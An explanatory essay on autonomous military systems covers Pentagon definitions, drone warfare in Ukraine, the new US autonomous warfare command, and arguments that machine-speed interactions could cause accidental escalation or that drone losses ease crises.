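# Widespread autonomous systems in the military: incidents, delegation and oversight

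## What is assumed, and how close armed forces are to it

An autonomous military system is a machine or program that, once activated, carries out a task without further human input. The task may be an attack, flying a route, searching the sea for survivors, taking ammunition to the front or sorting through video. Drones with some autonomous functions are already routine in the war in Ukraine, and the United States is reorganising its forces to buy such machines in large numbers. Diplomats have discussed limits on autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose members meet in Geneva and decide by consensus. People disagree about what follows once these systems are common: whether accidents multiply, whether an accident could start or widen a war, how far people hand their decisions to software, and who can check what the systems do.

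### Many narrow machines, no machine commander

The assumption is that narrow systems do many military jobs. A narrow system handles one kind of task, such as navigation or target recognition, and has no general competence outside it. For example, one program picks out tanks in infrared video and another steers a supply boat. People and ordinary software connect these systems, with no machine commander that understands the war as a whole and directs the rest.

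The assumption that autonomous systems are widespread does not specify how reliable they are, how much control humans keep, or who owns them. A fleet that fails once in a million sorties raises different worries from one that fails once in a hundred. Human control could range from a person approving every shot to nobody watching at all. The owners could be just two rival powers, or could also include small states and armed groups. Much of the disagreement about autonomous systems comes from people making different assumptions on these points without saying so.

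Treating the machines as separate systems also guards against the common mistake of judging them all alike. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, sort military uses of artificial intelligence into decision support, weapons, logistics and mission support, developing tactics, and office administration. They argue that a criticism of one type of system often doesn't apply to another. For example, an officer may trust a list of suggested targets too much, but that worry doesn't apply to a boat that delivers fuel.

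The weakest part of the assumption is probably that no machine acts as a commander. Breaking Defense describes a Pentagon project, Agent Network, to develop semi-autonomous software agents for "battle management and decision support, from campaign planning to kill chain execution". (The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it.) *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, similarly forecasts that the software that coordinates drones will eventually make decisions along the whole chain, in attack and defence. Such software could still be narrow, managing battles and nothing else, but its role would be much closer to a commander's than a patrol drone's is. If it came to plan campaigns without a person, conclusions that assume separate machines would need to be re-examined.

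### The terms, applied to one patrol drone

In a hypothetical case, a coastal state flies a drone along a disputed sea boundary. The drone carries a camera and, in some versions, a small missile. The neighbour's navy patrols the other side, and fishing boats from both countries cross the boundary all day.

The most widely cited definitions come from the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the policy also known as Directive 3000.09. It defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets" with no further action by an operator. To engage a target is to use force against it. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, matches these categories to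 the more familiar terms human in, on or out of the loop.

| What the drone and its software do | What the person does | Term |
|---|---|---|
| Send back video and obey the controls | Flies, picks the target, fires | Remote control |
| Mark suspicious boats and rank them on a screen | Decides whether any of them is a target | Decision-support system |
| Home in on one boat, even after the radio link drops | Chooses that boat | Semi-autonomous weapon, human in the loop |
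| Find and attack any boat of a set type in a set area | Watches and can stop the attack | Operator-supervised autonomous weapon, human on the loop |
| Do the same with no link to shore | Nothing after activation | Autonomous weapon, human out of the loop |

An unarmed drone that patrols by itself is also an autonomous system, but not a weapon, so the directive does not apply to it.

The primer contrasts supervised weapons with autonomous ones, while the directive counts supervised weapons as a kind of autonomous weapon. The directive's usage is more useful because an officer who is able to stop an attack may be looking at another screen, and if the enemy jams the link, a drone can change mid-mission from the category in the fourth row of the table to the one in the fifth.

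Whether a weapon is semi-autonomous or autonomous depends as much on the operator's instruction as on the machine. The directive treats a particular flotilla as a specific target group, but not a particular model of tank or aircraft. An operator who sends a drone against the four boats moored at the north pier is therefore using a semi-autonomous weapon. If she sends the same drone, with the same code, against any boat of that model within ten kilometres, she is using an autonomous one. The classification of homing missiles that lock on after launch also depends partly on how crews use them. The directive classes these missiles as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics make it as likely as possible that the seeker will find only the targets the operator chose.

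A decision-support system finds, ranks or recommends targets or actions and leaves the formal decision to a person. Wood and colleagues note that armed forces have used such systems since the 1970s, at first with hand-built decision trees and now increasingly with models that learn from data. In the patrol example, a computer on shore might combine the drone's video with radar and list the five boats most likely to be smuggling arms. The software supports the duty officer's decision if he studies each boat, but if he approves whichever is at the top of the list, he has in effect delegated the decision to the software, although no rule has changed. This is delegation by practice rather than by policy. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt.

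CSIS would go further and change the definition itself. Its paper argues that the directive's test concerns the human role in targeting, not what a system consists of, so software that assigns targets to drones and orders the strike without a person should count as an autonomous weapon, even though it stays on a server. This is a persuasive reading of the directive's wording. The Congressional Research Service reports that international forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons, and *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) finds the same lack of agreement around the Pentagon's own push to put AI into weapons. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 also ordered an update of the US directive within 90 days.

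An incident is an unintended attack, collision, intrusion, seizure or loss that involves a military system. An incident occurs if the drone fires on a trawler because its software mistook a mast for a gun, if it strays over the neighbour's waters because of bad navigation data, or if it falls into the sea and the neighbour's sailors haul it aboard. If the supervising officer stops the missile launch in time, the event is a near miss.

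The directive has a narrower term, unintended engagement, for force used against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to attack. This covers the trawler but not the stray flight. The directive defines failure very broadly, to include human error, coding mistakes, jamming, decoys and unforeseen situations on the battlefield, so a drone that works exactly as designed but attacks a decoy has failed in this sense.

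An incident is not yet an escalation. Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that at least one side regards as significant. If the neighbour accepts an apology for the trawler, nothing has escalated. When something does escalate, it can happen in any of these ways:

- Deliberate escalation: the commander orders the drone to sink a naval patrol boat, knows that the neighbour will see this as a step up, and accepts it.
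- Inadvertent escalation: the commander sends the drone to photograph a harbour and thinks of it as routine. The neighbour keeps missiles beside that harbour, reads the flight as preparation for a strike, and puts its fleet to sea. The act was deliberate, but its author did not expect the other side to find it escalatory.
- Accidental escalation: the drone fires on a naval vessel that nobody in authority meant to attack, and the neighbour fires back.

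Autonomous weapons make inadvertent and accidental escalation harder to tell apart. When a sailor fires at a ship, it is usually clear which ship he meant, but a commander who activates an autonomous drone authorises attacks on a class of targets without knowing which of them it will meet. Suppose he allows attacks on fast naval boats within a marked area, and the drone sinks one that had come in to pick up a stranded crew. If this provokes a furious response that he did not foresee, the escalation is inadvertent, because he intended attacks of that kind. If the drone had sunk a ferry instead, the escalation would be accidental, though the two cases may look much the same to the neighbour.

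### Ukraine and Russia: mostly drones, mostly with people behind them

CSIS estimates that drones now fly roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides of the war in Ukraine. It also reports that in October 2025 Russia launched about 5,300 Shahed-type drones, which crash into their targets, and 222 cruise and ballistic missiles in long-range attacks on Ukrainian cities, or nearly 24 drones for each missile. *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*, a September 2026 Reuters report in The Straits Times, gives an estimate that drones cause about 70 percent of Russian casualties. Missions and casualties are different measures, so the second estimate does not confirm the first, but both suggest that drones carry out most strikes in the war.

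Neither figure measures autonomy. Most of these aircraft need a continuous link to a human operator, who navigates, identifies the target and triggers the attack. According to CSIS, most of them crash or drift off course when jamming, terrain or distance cuts that link. A typical strike still takes several people per drone. When a crew programs fixed coordinates before launch, the drone does not select its target, however far it flies without an operator.

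Assisted targeting has become routine. A person chooses the target, and software helps to recognise it or steer the drone towards it. Wood and colleagues use the phrase "last mile targeting" for AI that takes over in weapons that have only limited autonomy or have lost contact with their operators. They distinguish this from systems that are wholly autonomous throughout an engagement and from swarms, in which many machines act in concert. News reports often treat these as the same thing. A drone that loses its link two hundred metres from a tank its pilot has already chosen needs much less autonomy than one that searches for tanks itself.

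Ukraine coordinates its drones with software called Delta. It began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers drew to help soldiers in the Donbas see what was in front of them. As units asked for more, it gained applications one at a time for keeping drones out of each other's way, telling friend from foe, streaming live video with AI analysis, and sending secure messages. According to CSIS, Delta now takes in data from reconnaissance drones, commercial satellites, acoustic sensors, electronic-warfare equipment, allied intelligence and civilians who report sightings through a chatbot. Ukraine has about 400 types of drone and uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month, which would be close to unmanageable without a shared picture of the battlefield. Russia is building an equivalent, Svod, and its drone units already use a civilian-driven set of tools named Glaz/Groza.

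In the terms of the patrol example, Delta is a decision-support system, or a collection of them. In the strike missions that CSIS describes, a commander still decides whether to engage. Delta is relevant to the assumption because it shows separate narrow tools working together across a whole army, with people connecting them at the point of attack.

### Has anyone fielded full autonomy?

The CSIS paper contradicts itself on how close armed forces are to full autonomy. It first says that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on the drone itself, and that Russia has come closest with its V2U drone. Later, while urging the United States to start experimenting at once, it says that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine and learning from every engagement.

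Some of the conflict may come from two different thresholds. The paper uses "end-to-end autonomy" to mean that a person gives the system a goal, and the system plans its route, navigates without GPS, finds and identifies the target and chooses how to strike it. Directive 3000.09 sets a much lower threshold, under which a weapon is autonomous if it selects and engages a target by itself. A drone that flies to a road its crew has chosen and dives at the first truck it recognises meets the directive's threshold but falls well short of end-to-end autonomy. The V2U could also fall between the two thresholds. But the paper calls the V2U "fully autonomous" as well, even in the passage that denies anyone has achieved end-to-end autonomy, so the different thresholds do not fully explain the conflict.

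Other sources do not resolve it. In March 2026 a Congressional Research Service primer described lethal autonomous weapons as "not yet in widespread development", which is hard to reconcile with regular Russian use. But the primer deals with American policy, and it lists the progress of US competitors among the open questions for Congress. Senior American officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States has developed or is developing such weapons.

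Target recognition and navigation aids seem to be in routine use in Ukraine, and Russia seems to be working on a drone with more autonomy than these aids provide. Some Russian weapons have plausibly met the directive's lower threshold in combat. It is unknown how often they choose their own targets, how often they choose correctly, and whether a person can call them off. Recovered V2Us would help answer these questions if investigators could read the software and mission logs and see whether an operator had designated the target before the strike.

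A weapon can also meet the directive's definition without being new or unusual. The Department of Defense exempts supervised autonomous weapons from its special senior review if they defend bases and crewed ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attack, and if they fire at objects and not at people. The controversy is mainly about weapons that go out and search for targets.

Russia has also changed how it organises its forces. A witness told the Senate Armed Services Committee in March 2026 that a specialised Russian drone command targets artillery, logistics and resupply hubs behind the front, and that it has sped up the Russian kill chain. The witness concluded that owning the technology matters less than organising a force around it.

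Much less is clear about China. The Straits Times names China and the United States as the two main drivers of advanced AI, and mentions security experts in both countries who want limits on AI in military systems, including nuclear weapons. The Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026), a memorandum by Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, puts the combined output of America's adversaries at millions of unmanned systems a year, without naming the countries or breaking down the total. (The Department of War has been the Pentagon's secondary name since September 2025.) These sources give reason to think that China has the means to field narrow autonomous systems in large numbers, but they do not show how many it has fielded or how much those systems do without a person.

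### The United States: large requests and a command on paper

In the same memorandum, of 29 June 2026, Hegseth conceded that the United States had been slow to field unmanned systems at scale. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, the Pentagon body that succeeded an earlier drone programme called Replicator, started in late 2025 with $225 million, according to CSIS. The budget request for fiscal year 2027 included roughly $54 billion for it, about 240 times as much. Inside Government Contracts, a site on procurement law, gives almost the same figures and puts the request's total for drone and counter-drone programmes at nearly $74 billion.

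Congress has not simply accepted the request. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports that the Senate Appropriations Committee's bill contains an additional $3 billion for the group. The administration had placed $53.6 billion for drone production in a separate package to be passed through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate approve certain spending by simple majority. MeriTalk does not link this sum to the group, but it is so close to the $54 billion request that the two probably overlap heavily. House appropriators called the reliance on reconciliation "risky and uncoordinated". Although the $54 billion is good evidence of what the Pentagon wants, it is therefore a poor guide to how much the Pentagon will be able to buy.

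Plans for a headquarters grew just as quickly. In April 2026 Hegseth told Congress to expect a sub-unified command for autonomous warfare. MeriTalk's *Hegseth Signals New Autonomous Warfare Sub-Unified Command* explains that this is a joint headquarters inside one of the larger combatant commands. On 30 September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, with powers over buying and personnel like those of an armed service. Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) quotes his reason: "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it." A memorandum of the same day created Project Agincourt, a one-year effort to prepare the command by 1 October 2027. U.S. Southern Command has had a separate Autonomous Warfare Command since April, as its *Southcom establishes Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) records.

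The planned Autonomous Warfare Command is a human headquarters, not a step towards a machine commander, and its approved mission is largely to build and sustain unmanned forces quickly and cheaply. The National Law Review describes it as still a concept. According to the Review, the president can create the command under existing law and must notify Congress within 60 days, though its special budget and buying powers may need legislation. But Vincent (2026), in the defence press article *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, writes that a new combatant command needs authorisation by statute. Senators have included a rival version in their defence policy bill, a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command with more limited buying authority.

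Meanwhile, Project Agincourt's leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, are going ahead. Their memorandum of 30 November, which Vincent obtained, sets a deadline of 7 January 2027 for sending the president a choice of commander, and provides that Hegseth can delegate his existing authorities if Congress does not legislate. Some testing of the systems may take place in war. In an earlier letter, described in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, West and Strasiser wrote that competitions, exercises and combat performance would decide which systems the Pentagon buys in quantity and which it cuts.

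The closest match to a world of many narrow machines is an Army order of 1 October 2026 that applies Project Agincourt to that service, because each item it lists is a separate system for a separate job. According to the National Law Review's summary, the Army is to speed up fielding by fiscal year 2028 of autonomous artillery and other fires, combat vehicles, resupply boats, and systems for breaching obstacles, reconnaissance and target acquisition, along with teams of crewed and uncrewed machines. The summary does not specify whether a person will be in the loop, on it or out of it for any of these systems.

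## The view that autonomy makes crises faster and harder to stop

In past crises, officers have usually had some time to check an alarm, call a superior or hold fire. People who think autonomous weapons threaten stability fear that this time would disappear if machines reacted to machines. Altmann and Sauer (2017) make the fullest version of this argument in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*. Jürgen Altmann, a physicist, and Frank Sauer, a scholar of international relations, both want a treaty that bans such weapons. Scharre (2016) raises a similar worry in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the Pentagon team that produced the first version of Directive 3000.09, asks armed forces to weigh the risk but doesn't call for a ban.

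Altmann and Sauer judge weapons by their effect on what Cold War strategists called crisis stability. A weapon is destabilising in this sense if it gives a state in a crisis a reason to attack quickly, before gathering reliable information and thinking through its options. Their main concern is swarms of drones. They accept that the escalation they describe would not occur unless both sides had such weapons.

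### Systems that meet for the first time in a crisis

Altmann and Sauer imagine two swarms close to each other when both governments think war could break out. The software on each side has a fraction of a second to react to signs of an attack, and it may have to fire or lose the swarm. A glint of sunlight that looks like a rocket flame, an abrupt turn or a malfunction could cause a false alarm. Each side can test its drones against copies of themselves, or against a guess at what the enemy has, but not against the enemy's actual software, which is secret. Neither would therefore know whether the two programs' reactions to each other would die down or escalate into more violence.

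The theory behind this worry comes from Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984). Perrow argued that accidents are rare but inevitable in systems that combine complex interaction with tight coupling, however well people run them. Complex interaction means that parts with no direct connection affect each other in ways nobody foresaw. Tight coupling means that a failure in one part spreads to the next too quickly for people to step in.

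Perrow's standard example, which Scharre retells, is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Moisture from a leaky seal got into an unrelated system and shut off two pumps that cooled the reactor. Emergency pumps started, but a valve that someone had left closed blocked their water, and a repair tag hid the valve's indicator light. Then a pressure-release valve opened as it should, but it stuck open and let cooling water escape as steam. Its indicator light had failed. All this took 13 seconds. The operators took eight minutes to discover the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to discover the stuck one.

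Scharre argues that autonomous weapons are open to accidents of this kind, and that they also face an enemy who is trying to cause them. The enemy can hack the software, feed it false data, or learn how it behaves and exploit that. Using many copies of the same software makes the problem worse, because thousands of drones might all make the same mistake in the same way, which thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to do. In Perrow's terms, requiring a person to approve each attack loosens the coupling, because one mistaken shot does not lead automatically to the next.

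Normal accident theory is much better at explaining why accidents happen than how often. An accident that is "inevitable over a long enough time" could happen once a year or once a century. Some organisations have done far better than the theory might suggest. The US Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. It then set up a strict safety programme called SUBSAFE, and in 2003 an admiral told Congress that the Navy had never lost a submarine certified under it. Scharre doubts that many services in many countries could keep up such discipline for every autonomous weapon. His doubt seems justified for forces that use up cheap drones by the hundred thousand.

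### The flash crash, and what markets have that battlefields lack

Competing programs already trade against each other in stock markets. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of American shares lost nearly 10 percent of its value within minutes. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war*, an article by a serving US Army battalion commander and two men who used to work in finance, puts the losses at about $1 trillion. Federal regulators traced the start to a program that sold a large block of futures contracts in 20 minutes, a sale that would normally have taken hours. High-frequency trading programs, which buy and sell in fractions of a second, then traded the contracts back and forth as prices fell, which made the fall steeper.

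The cause of the crash is still disputed. Scharre recounts that the US Justice Department indicted a London trader in 2015 for manipulating the market with his own algorithms, and that a senior regulator held him significantly responsible for one of the conditions that led to the crash. Other research points to a combination of causes. The case would still be relevant to war if manipulation played a part, because an enemy would also look for programs that react predictably.

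Altmann and Sauer also cite a smaller case from April 2011, when the pricing programs of two Amazon sellers reacted to each other until an out-of-print biology textbook was listed at $23.7 million. The rise took weeks, nobody bought the book, and one of the sellers eventually stepped in.

Exchanges use circuit breakers, rules that halt trading when prices move too fast, to stop a sudden fall from setting off further falls. The New York Stock Exchange introduced market-wide breakers after the Black Monday crash of 1987, and American markets added breakers for single stocks after 2010. Sharp falls still happen, and more than 1,000 breakers tripped on one day in August 2015. Breakers work because every trader has to obey the exchange. In war, Scharre writes, "there is no arbiter to call 'time out'". He made the same point in December 2025 on the podcast 80,000 Hours, where he called the military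 equivalent of a flash crash a "flash war".

The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law article proposes a substitute for the missing arbiter. States would agree on a measure of escalation, based for example on the number of combatants, fronts and types of weapon, and a treaty would require a circuit breaker in every military AI system. If the measure rose too fast, all sides would pause or reduce offensive action while continuing surveillance. The article acknowledges that an aggressor might achieve its aims while staying below the threshold. Trust is probably the bigger problem. Altmann and Sauer, writing about how to verify a ban, observe that a state could change its software back within minutes of an inspection. A state could disable a breaker just as quickly.

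Physical limits also weaken the comparison with markets. A trading program can act thousands of times before a drone has flown a hundred metres, and drones run out of fuel and ammunition. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law article suggests that a flash war could develop even more rapidly than a flash crash. That is hard to believe of boats and aircraft unless they are already within range of each other, but easier to believe of computer networks. Rodriguez, who interviewed Scharre for the podcast, says in her summary that logistics hold back physical warfare, while cyberwarfare already moves at machine speed.

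*The AI Risk Spectrum*, a 2025 survey of dangers from AI, repeats the flash crash comparison, with missiles in place of stocks. None of these works reports a case in which two military systems escalated out of control in this way. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that evidence for one step of a catastrophe does not automatically support the other steps. The crash is good evidence that competing programs can amplify each other faster than people can react, but it does not show how often weapons would do so or whether governments would then go to war.

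### An invented example: two patrol systems that answer each other

Suppose two neighbouring states, A and B, each use software to decide how many drones to send towards their sea boundary. Each system multiplies the number of drones the other state last sent by a fixed number, *a* for A's system and *b* for B's. After a false alarm, A sends 10 drones. B responds with 10 × *b*, and A then sends 10 × *b* × *a*. Each full round therefore multiplies the number A sends by *ab*, and after *n* rounds A sends 10 × (*ab*)ⁿ drones.

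| Full rounds | A sends, if *a* = 1.5 and *b* = 0.8 (*ab* = 1.2) | A sends, if *a* = 1.5 and *b* = 0.6 (*ab* = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 12 | 9 |
| 2 | 14 | 8 |
| 5 | 25 | 6 |
| 10 | 62 | 3 |
| 20 | 383 | 1 |

(Drone numbers are rounded.) If *ab* is above 1, each round is larger than the last until something outside the formula stops the exchange. If *ab* is below 1, the exchange dies out. If *ab* is exactly 1, it continues at the same level.

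In the growing case, B always sends fewer drones than it faces. B's engineers could look at their rule, which answers 10 drones with eight, and reasonably call it restrained. The exchange still grows because A overreacts by more than B holds back. Neither side can tell from its own software whether the pair is safe, because that depends on the product of the two sides' response ratios and each side knows only its own. The lack of joint testing is therefore central to the argument.

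If each answer takes two seconds, a round takes four, and A reaches 62 drones in 40 seconds. If an officer needs a minute to understand what is on her screen, 154 drones will be on their way by the time she does.

Suppose instead that both states require a person to approve each answer, which takes two minutes. Ten rounds then take 40 minutes. If the officers approve whatever the software proposes, A still ends up sending 62 drones, because the pause slows the exchange without changing *ab*. The pause helps only if someone uses it to choose a different answer. If A's commander halves *a* to 0.75 at this point, *ab* falls to 0.6, and five rounds later A sends about five drones. If he sends none, the exchange ends at once. Either side can shrink or end the exchange this way without the other's agreement.

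The pause can also make things worse, because a frightened commander might raise *a* to 2, which would make *ab* 1.6. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law article similarly notes that human investors deepened the 2010 crash by selling in alarm. It also predicts that commanders with only minutes to decide will defer to the machine's recommendation.

Real systems would not use constant multipliers, and drones are not the only measure of a military move. Nobody outside the armed forces seems to know what values of *a* and *b* real patrol software would have. The example gives the condition for a runaway exchange but does not show how often that condition holds.

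### How little time would people have?

Altmann and Sauer write that both superpowers received false warnings of nuclear attack several times during the Cold War, and each time people checked and held back. They had time to check because ballistic missiles took 10 to 30 minutes to arrive and bombers took hours. If swarms were only a few seconds of flight from each other, people could do little more than set general directions beforehand.

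Scharre asks how much damage a weapon could do between the moment it starts to fail and the moment a person can correct it. He compares two weapons that home in on radars. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar its crew has picked. The Harpy, a drone that destroys itself on impact, can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours. If both had the same faulty seeker, the Harpy would be more likely to come across a wrong target. With either weapon, the crew could stop launching more, but it might not be able to recall a Harpy already in the air. A reusable drone with several missiles could repeat the mistake until it had fired them all.

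The concern about time has since become more common. Scharre raised it in March 2026 in *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare*, a commentary published by his think tank, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). He expects swarms to overwhelm human defenders, who will respond with more autonomy, and people will then have more machine decisions to supervise than they can follow. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) studies three ways smaller conflicts could raise the danger from AI and finds that shorter decision time is one factor common to all three.

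The shortage of time is more severe for some tasks than for others. A ship under attack by several missiles has too little time for a person to approve each shot, and Scharre counts at least 30 countries with defences that can fire under supervision without waiting for approval. He thinks a person could keep approving targets with little delay in many other tasks. A drone watching fishing boats, for example, has more time to decide. Jamming seldom cuts off all communication, and an officer in a nearby vehicle could use a short-range link that is hard to jam. The argument is strongest when armed systems are already within range of each other and each can destroy the other almost immediately.

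### The pressure to strike first

Speed also affects whether people decide to strike first. Suppose a commander has 100 drones and faces a rival with the same number. She expects to lose 30 if she strikes first, 70 if the rival does, and none if nobody strikes. Counting only drones, she does better to strike once she puts the chance of an attack above 30/70, or about 43 percent. If faster weapons change the losses to five for whoever strikes first and 95 for the other side, that threshold drops to 5/95, or about 5 percent. The rival can do the same calculation, which gives her a reason to raise her estimate of an attack. Real commanders also consider the harm from the war that would follow, so their thresholds would be higher, but the threshold still falls as the advantage of striking first grows.

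Altmann and Sauer think swarms would increase this advantage because they can attack from many directions at once and are hard to stop. They add that the machines are cheap and put fewer of the attacker's soldiers at risk, which makes using force politically easier. They concede that none of these factors is radically new by itself, and base their argument on the combination.

The most serious version of this view concerns nuclear weapons. Swarms could attack launchers, command posts and antennas, and underwater drones could help find submarines that carry nuclear missiles. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly argues that if autonomous weapons can quickly knock out nuclear forces, every nuclear power has to assume it may lose its ability to retaliate.

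It is doubtful that small drones could carry out a disarming strike. Altmann and Sauer put the payload of the smallest at a few hundred grams, and accept that an attacker might have little confidence in such a strike. They claim that the mere possibility would make nuclear rivals more nervous. This is plausible, but a claim about fear is much harder to test than one about damage.

Cheap drones could also reduce the pressure to strike first. A force spread over hundreds of trucks and boats is harder to destroy in one attack than a force concentrated at a few air bases, so its owner risks less by waiting. Altmann and Sauer treat the resilience of swarms as a problem for the defender and do not consider this effect.

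### Restraint that software misses, and attacks nobody ordered

In a crisis, a state can show that it does not want war by turning its ships away from a boundary, or by having its aircraft follow an intruder without locking on to it. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that people can also work with very vague orders, such as "You're allowed to use force to defend yourself, but don't start a war." He is not sure that AI systems would understand the consequences of their actions in the same way, and thinks more autonomy would make something like the Cuban Missile Crisis more brittle. He also mentions Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 dismissed a computer warning of five American missiles, partly because an attack with only five made no sense.

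Scharre's interviewer objected that language models already seem able to understand context and stakes, and that developers could train them to be cautious. Scharre had conceded earlier that AI systems might come to understand such things. The objection is somewhat persuasive for software that advises a headquarters, but much less so for the narrow systems assumed here, since a program that recognises boats has no information about a summit the next morning. Engineers could give it some rules, such as never attacking a vessel that is moving away, but an enemy who discovered that rule could fire while sailing away.

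It can also be unclear whether anyone ordered an attack. Scharre points out that a Harpy cannot return, so a crew that launches one has already decided to use force. But a state can send a reusable autonomous drone on patrol before any fighting has begun, and the software may then in effect decide to start it. If the drone sinks a naval boat, the other side cannot easily tell whether a commander wanted this. According to Altmann and Sauer, a remotely controlled weapon and an autonomous one may look identical from outside, because the difference is in the software.

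The owner can call to say the attack was a malfunction, but a government that had ordered it might say the same. Scharre describes this problem in the Petrov case, where Moscow could have used the hotline to ask whether Washington had launched missiles, but a denial would have been worthless because an attacker would deny it too. In some cases the victim may not know whom to call. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns of weapons that are very hard to trace, though its examples are sophisticated cyberattacks and slow-acting biological weapons, not drones.

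This uncertainty could also help keep the peace. A government that does not want a war can accept the claim that an attack was a malfunction, whether or not it believes it. But a state that wanted to test its neighbour with small attacks could use the same excuse.

### Rules that damp the exchange and software that waits

Some of these dangers come from choices that programmers and commanders could make differently. Altmann and Sauer report that supporters of autonomous weapons argue that a machine has no instinct for self-preservation, so it can delay returning fire. A sailor who thinks a missile is coming at him may shoot at once, but a state can program an unmanned boat to hold fire even if that means being hit.

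Scharre sets out three rules for an unmanned vehicle that loses contact with its operators. Under a fail-safe rule, it attacks only targets a person has already approved and defends itself only by jamming or other non-lethal means. Under a fail-dangerous rule, it may also use limited lethal force to defend itself. Under a fail-deadly rule, it may attack targets that nobody has approved. In the patrol example, a fail-safe system has a multiplier of zero for any new use of lethal force, so it breaks the chain whatever the other side's software does.

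Fixed limits can also stop escalation. If A's system may never send more than 20 drones without approval, the growing exchange in the table levels off at 20 drones on A's side and 16 on B's, and stays there until someone looks at it.

A rule that sounds moderate may not prevent escalation. Suppose both states tell their systems to match the other side's move exactly, so that *a* and *b* are both 1. If each system overestimates the other's move by 10 percent because its designers preferred to assume the worst, *ab* becomes 1.21 and 10 drones grow to 67 in ten rounds.

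Fixed rules can also cause escalation. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a future in which leaders program red lines into their drone fleets and tighten them to look tough. The automatic response to one violation crosses a deeper red line on the other side, which triggers another response, and the exchange continues to escalate. Leaders find the rules hard to loosen because doing so looks weak. The scenario ends with almost everyone dead. That ending requires many further assumptions, but the early steps require only that each response be larger than what provoked it. Whether a fixed rule calms an exchange depends on the size of the response it prescribes.

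It is less clear that armed forces would choose software that waits. Altmann and Sauer think leading states are unlikely to agree to limit encounters between autonomous systems, especially swarms, because each state would give up too much military capability. Scharre is less convinced that speed is so valuable, at least in attack, where he finds the value of fully autonomous weapons unclear. Exercises could help to settle this by having two equal forces fight repeatedly, with one delaying its response by a second, ten seconds or a minute. If the delayed force loses only a few more drones when it waits a minute, a state can accept software that waits for a person, but if it loses most of its fleet by waiting one second, commanders will be under heavy pressure to remove the delay.

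## The view that losing machines is safer than losing people

Armed forces will sometimes lose a boat or an aircraft because its software held fire. Some researchers think crises are safer when armed forces can accept such losses, because nobody has died and both governments can let the matter drop. Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT who also commands a US Air Force reserve squadron, makes the fullest case for this in *Wargame of Drones* (2022) and his book *The Remote Revolution* (2025). He writes mainly about how governments react to the loss of a drone. Roboticists and defence analysts have added arguments about how machines behave under fire.

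Put together, the case has five premises:

1. A government that loses a machine feels less need to retaliate than one that loses a crew.
2. A machine does not have to fire first to save itself.
3. A machine's logs can show what happened.
4. A machine does not tire, panic or take revenge.
5. Incidents do not become so much more frequent that the total danger rises anyway.

The case needs the last premise because the others concern only how dangerous a single incident is.

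### Why a lost drone creates less demand for revenge

Lin-Greenberg distinguishes between instrumental and emotional reasons for retaliating. A government with instrumental reasons wants to prevent the next attack, so it destroys the missile site or shows that attacks have consequences. It usually scales this response to the harm it suffered, so a small loss justifies only a small response. Emotional reasons come from anger over deaths, which makes people want to punish the attacker and willing to take more risks to do it. Both kinds of reason are weaker when the loss is a drone. The American MC-12, a crewed reconnaissance plane, costs $17 million, while a Predator drone that can do similar work costs just over $4 million, but Lin-Greenberg expects leaders to care much more about the crew than about the money.

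A government can also keep quiet about a lost drone, which is difficult when the other side holds a prisoner. In 1960 the Soviet Union shot down and captured the American pilot Gary Powers, and a summit between Eisenhower and Khrushchev collapsed. Lin-Greenberg suggests in MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* that the summit would very likely have gone ahead if the aircraft had been a drone. He reasons that Moscow would have been embarrassed to admit that a drone had entered its airspace, and Washington would have ignored the loss. Nobody can check this guess, but it illustrates what he calls an off-ramp, a way for leaders to leave a crisis without fighting or losing face.

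Lin-Greenberg writes that drones also add "new rungs on the escalation ladder". A state that objects to a crewed patrol plane can protest or shoot it down, which would probably kill someone. If the plane is a drone, the state can shoot it down without killing anyone. Several real shoot-downs and his war games with military participants fit this account, at least for remotely piloted aircraft.

He accepts that restraint has limits. Repeated losses could provoke a stronger response, especially from a state with few drones. Five drones are 1 percent of a fleet of 500 but half of a fleet of ten. Large fleets should therefore make individual losses easier to bear. But if machines do many of an armed force's jobs, losing them can leave it without surveillance or short of supplies.

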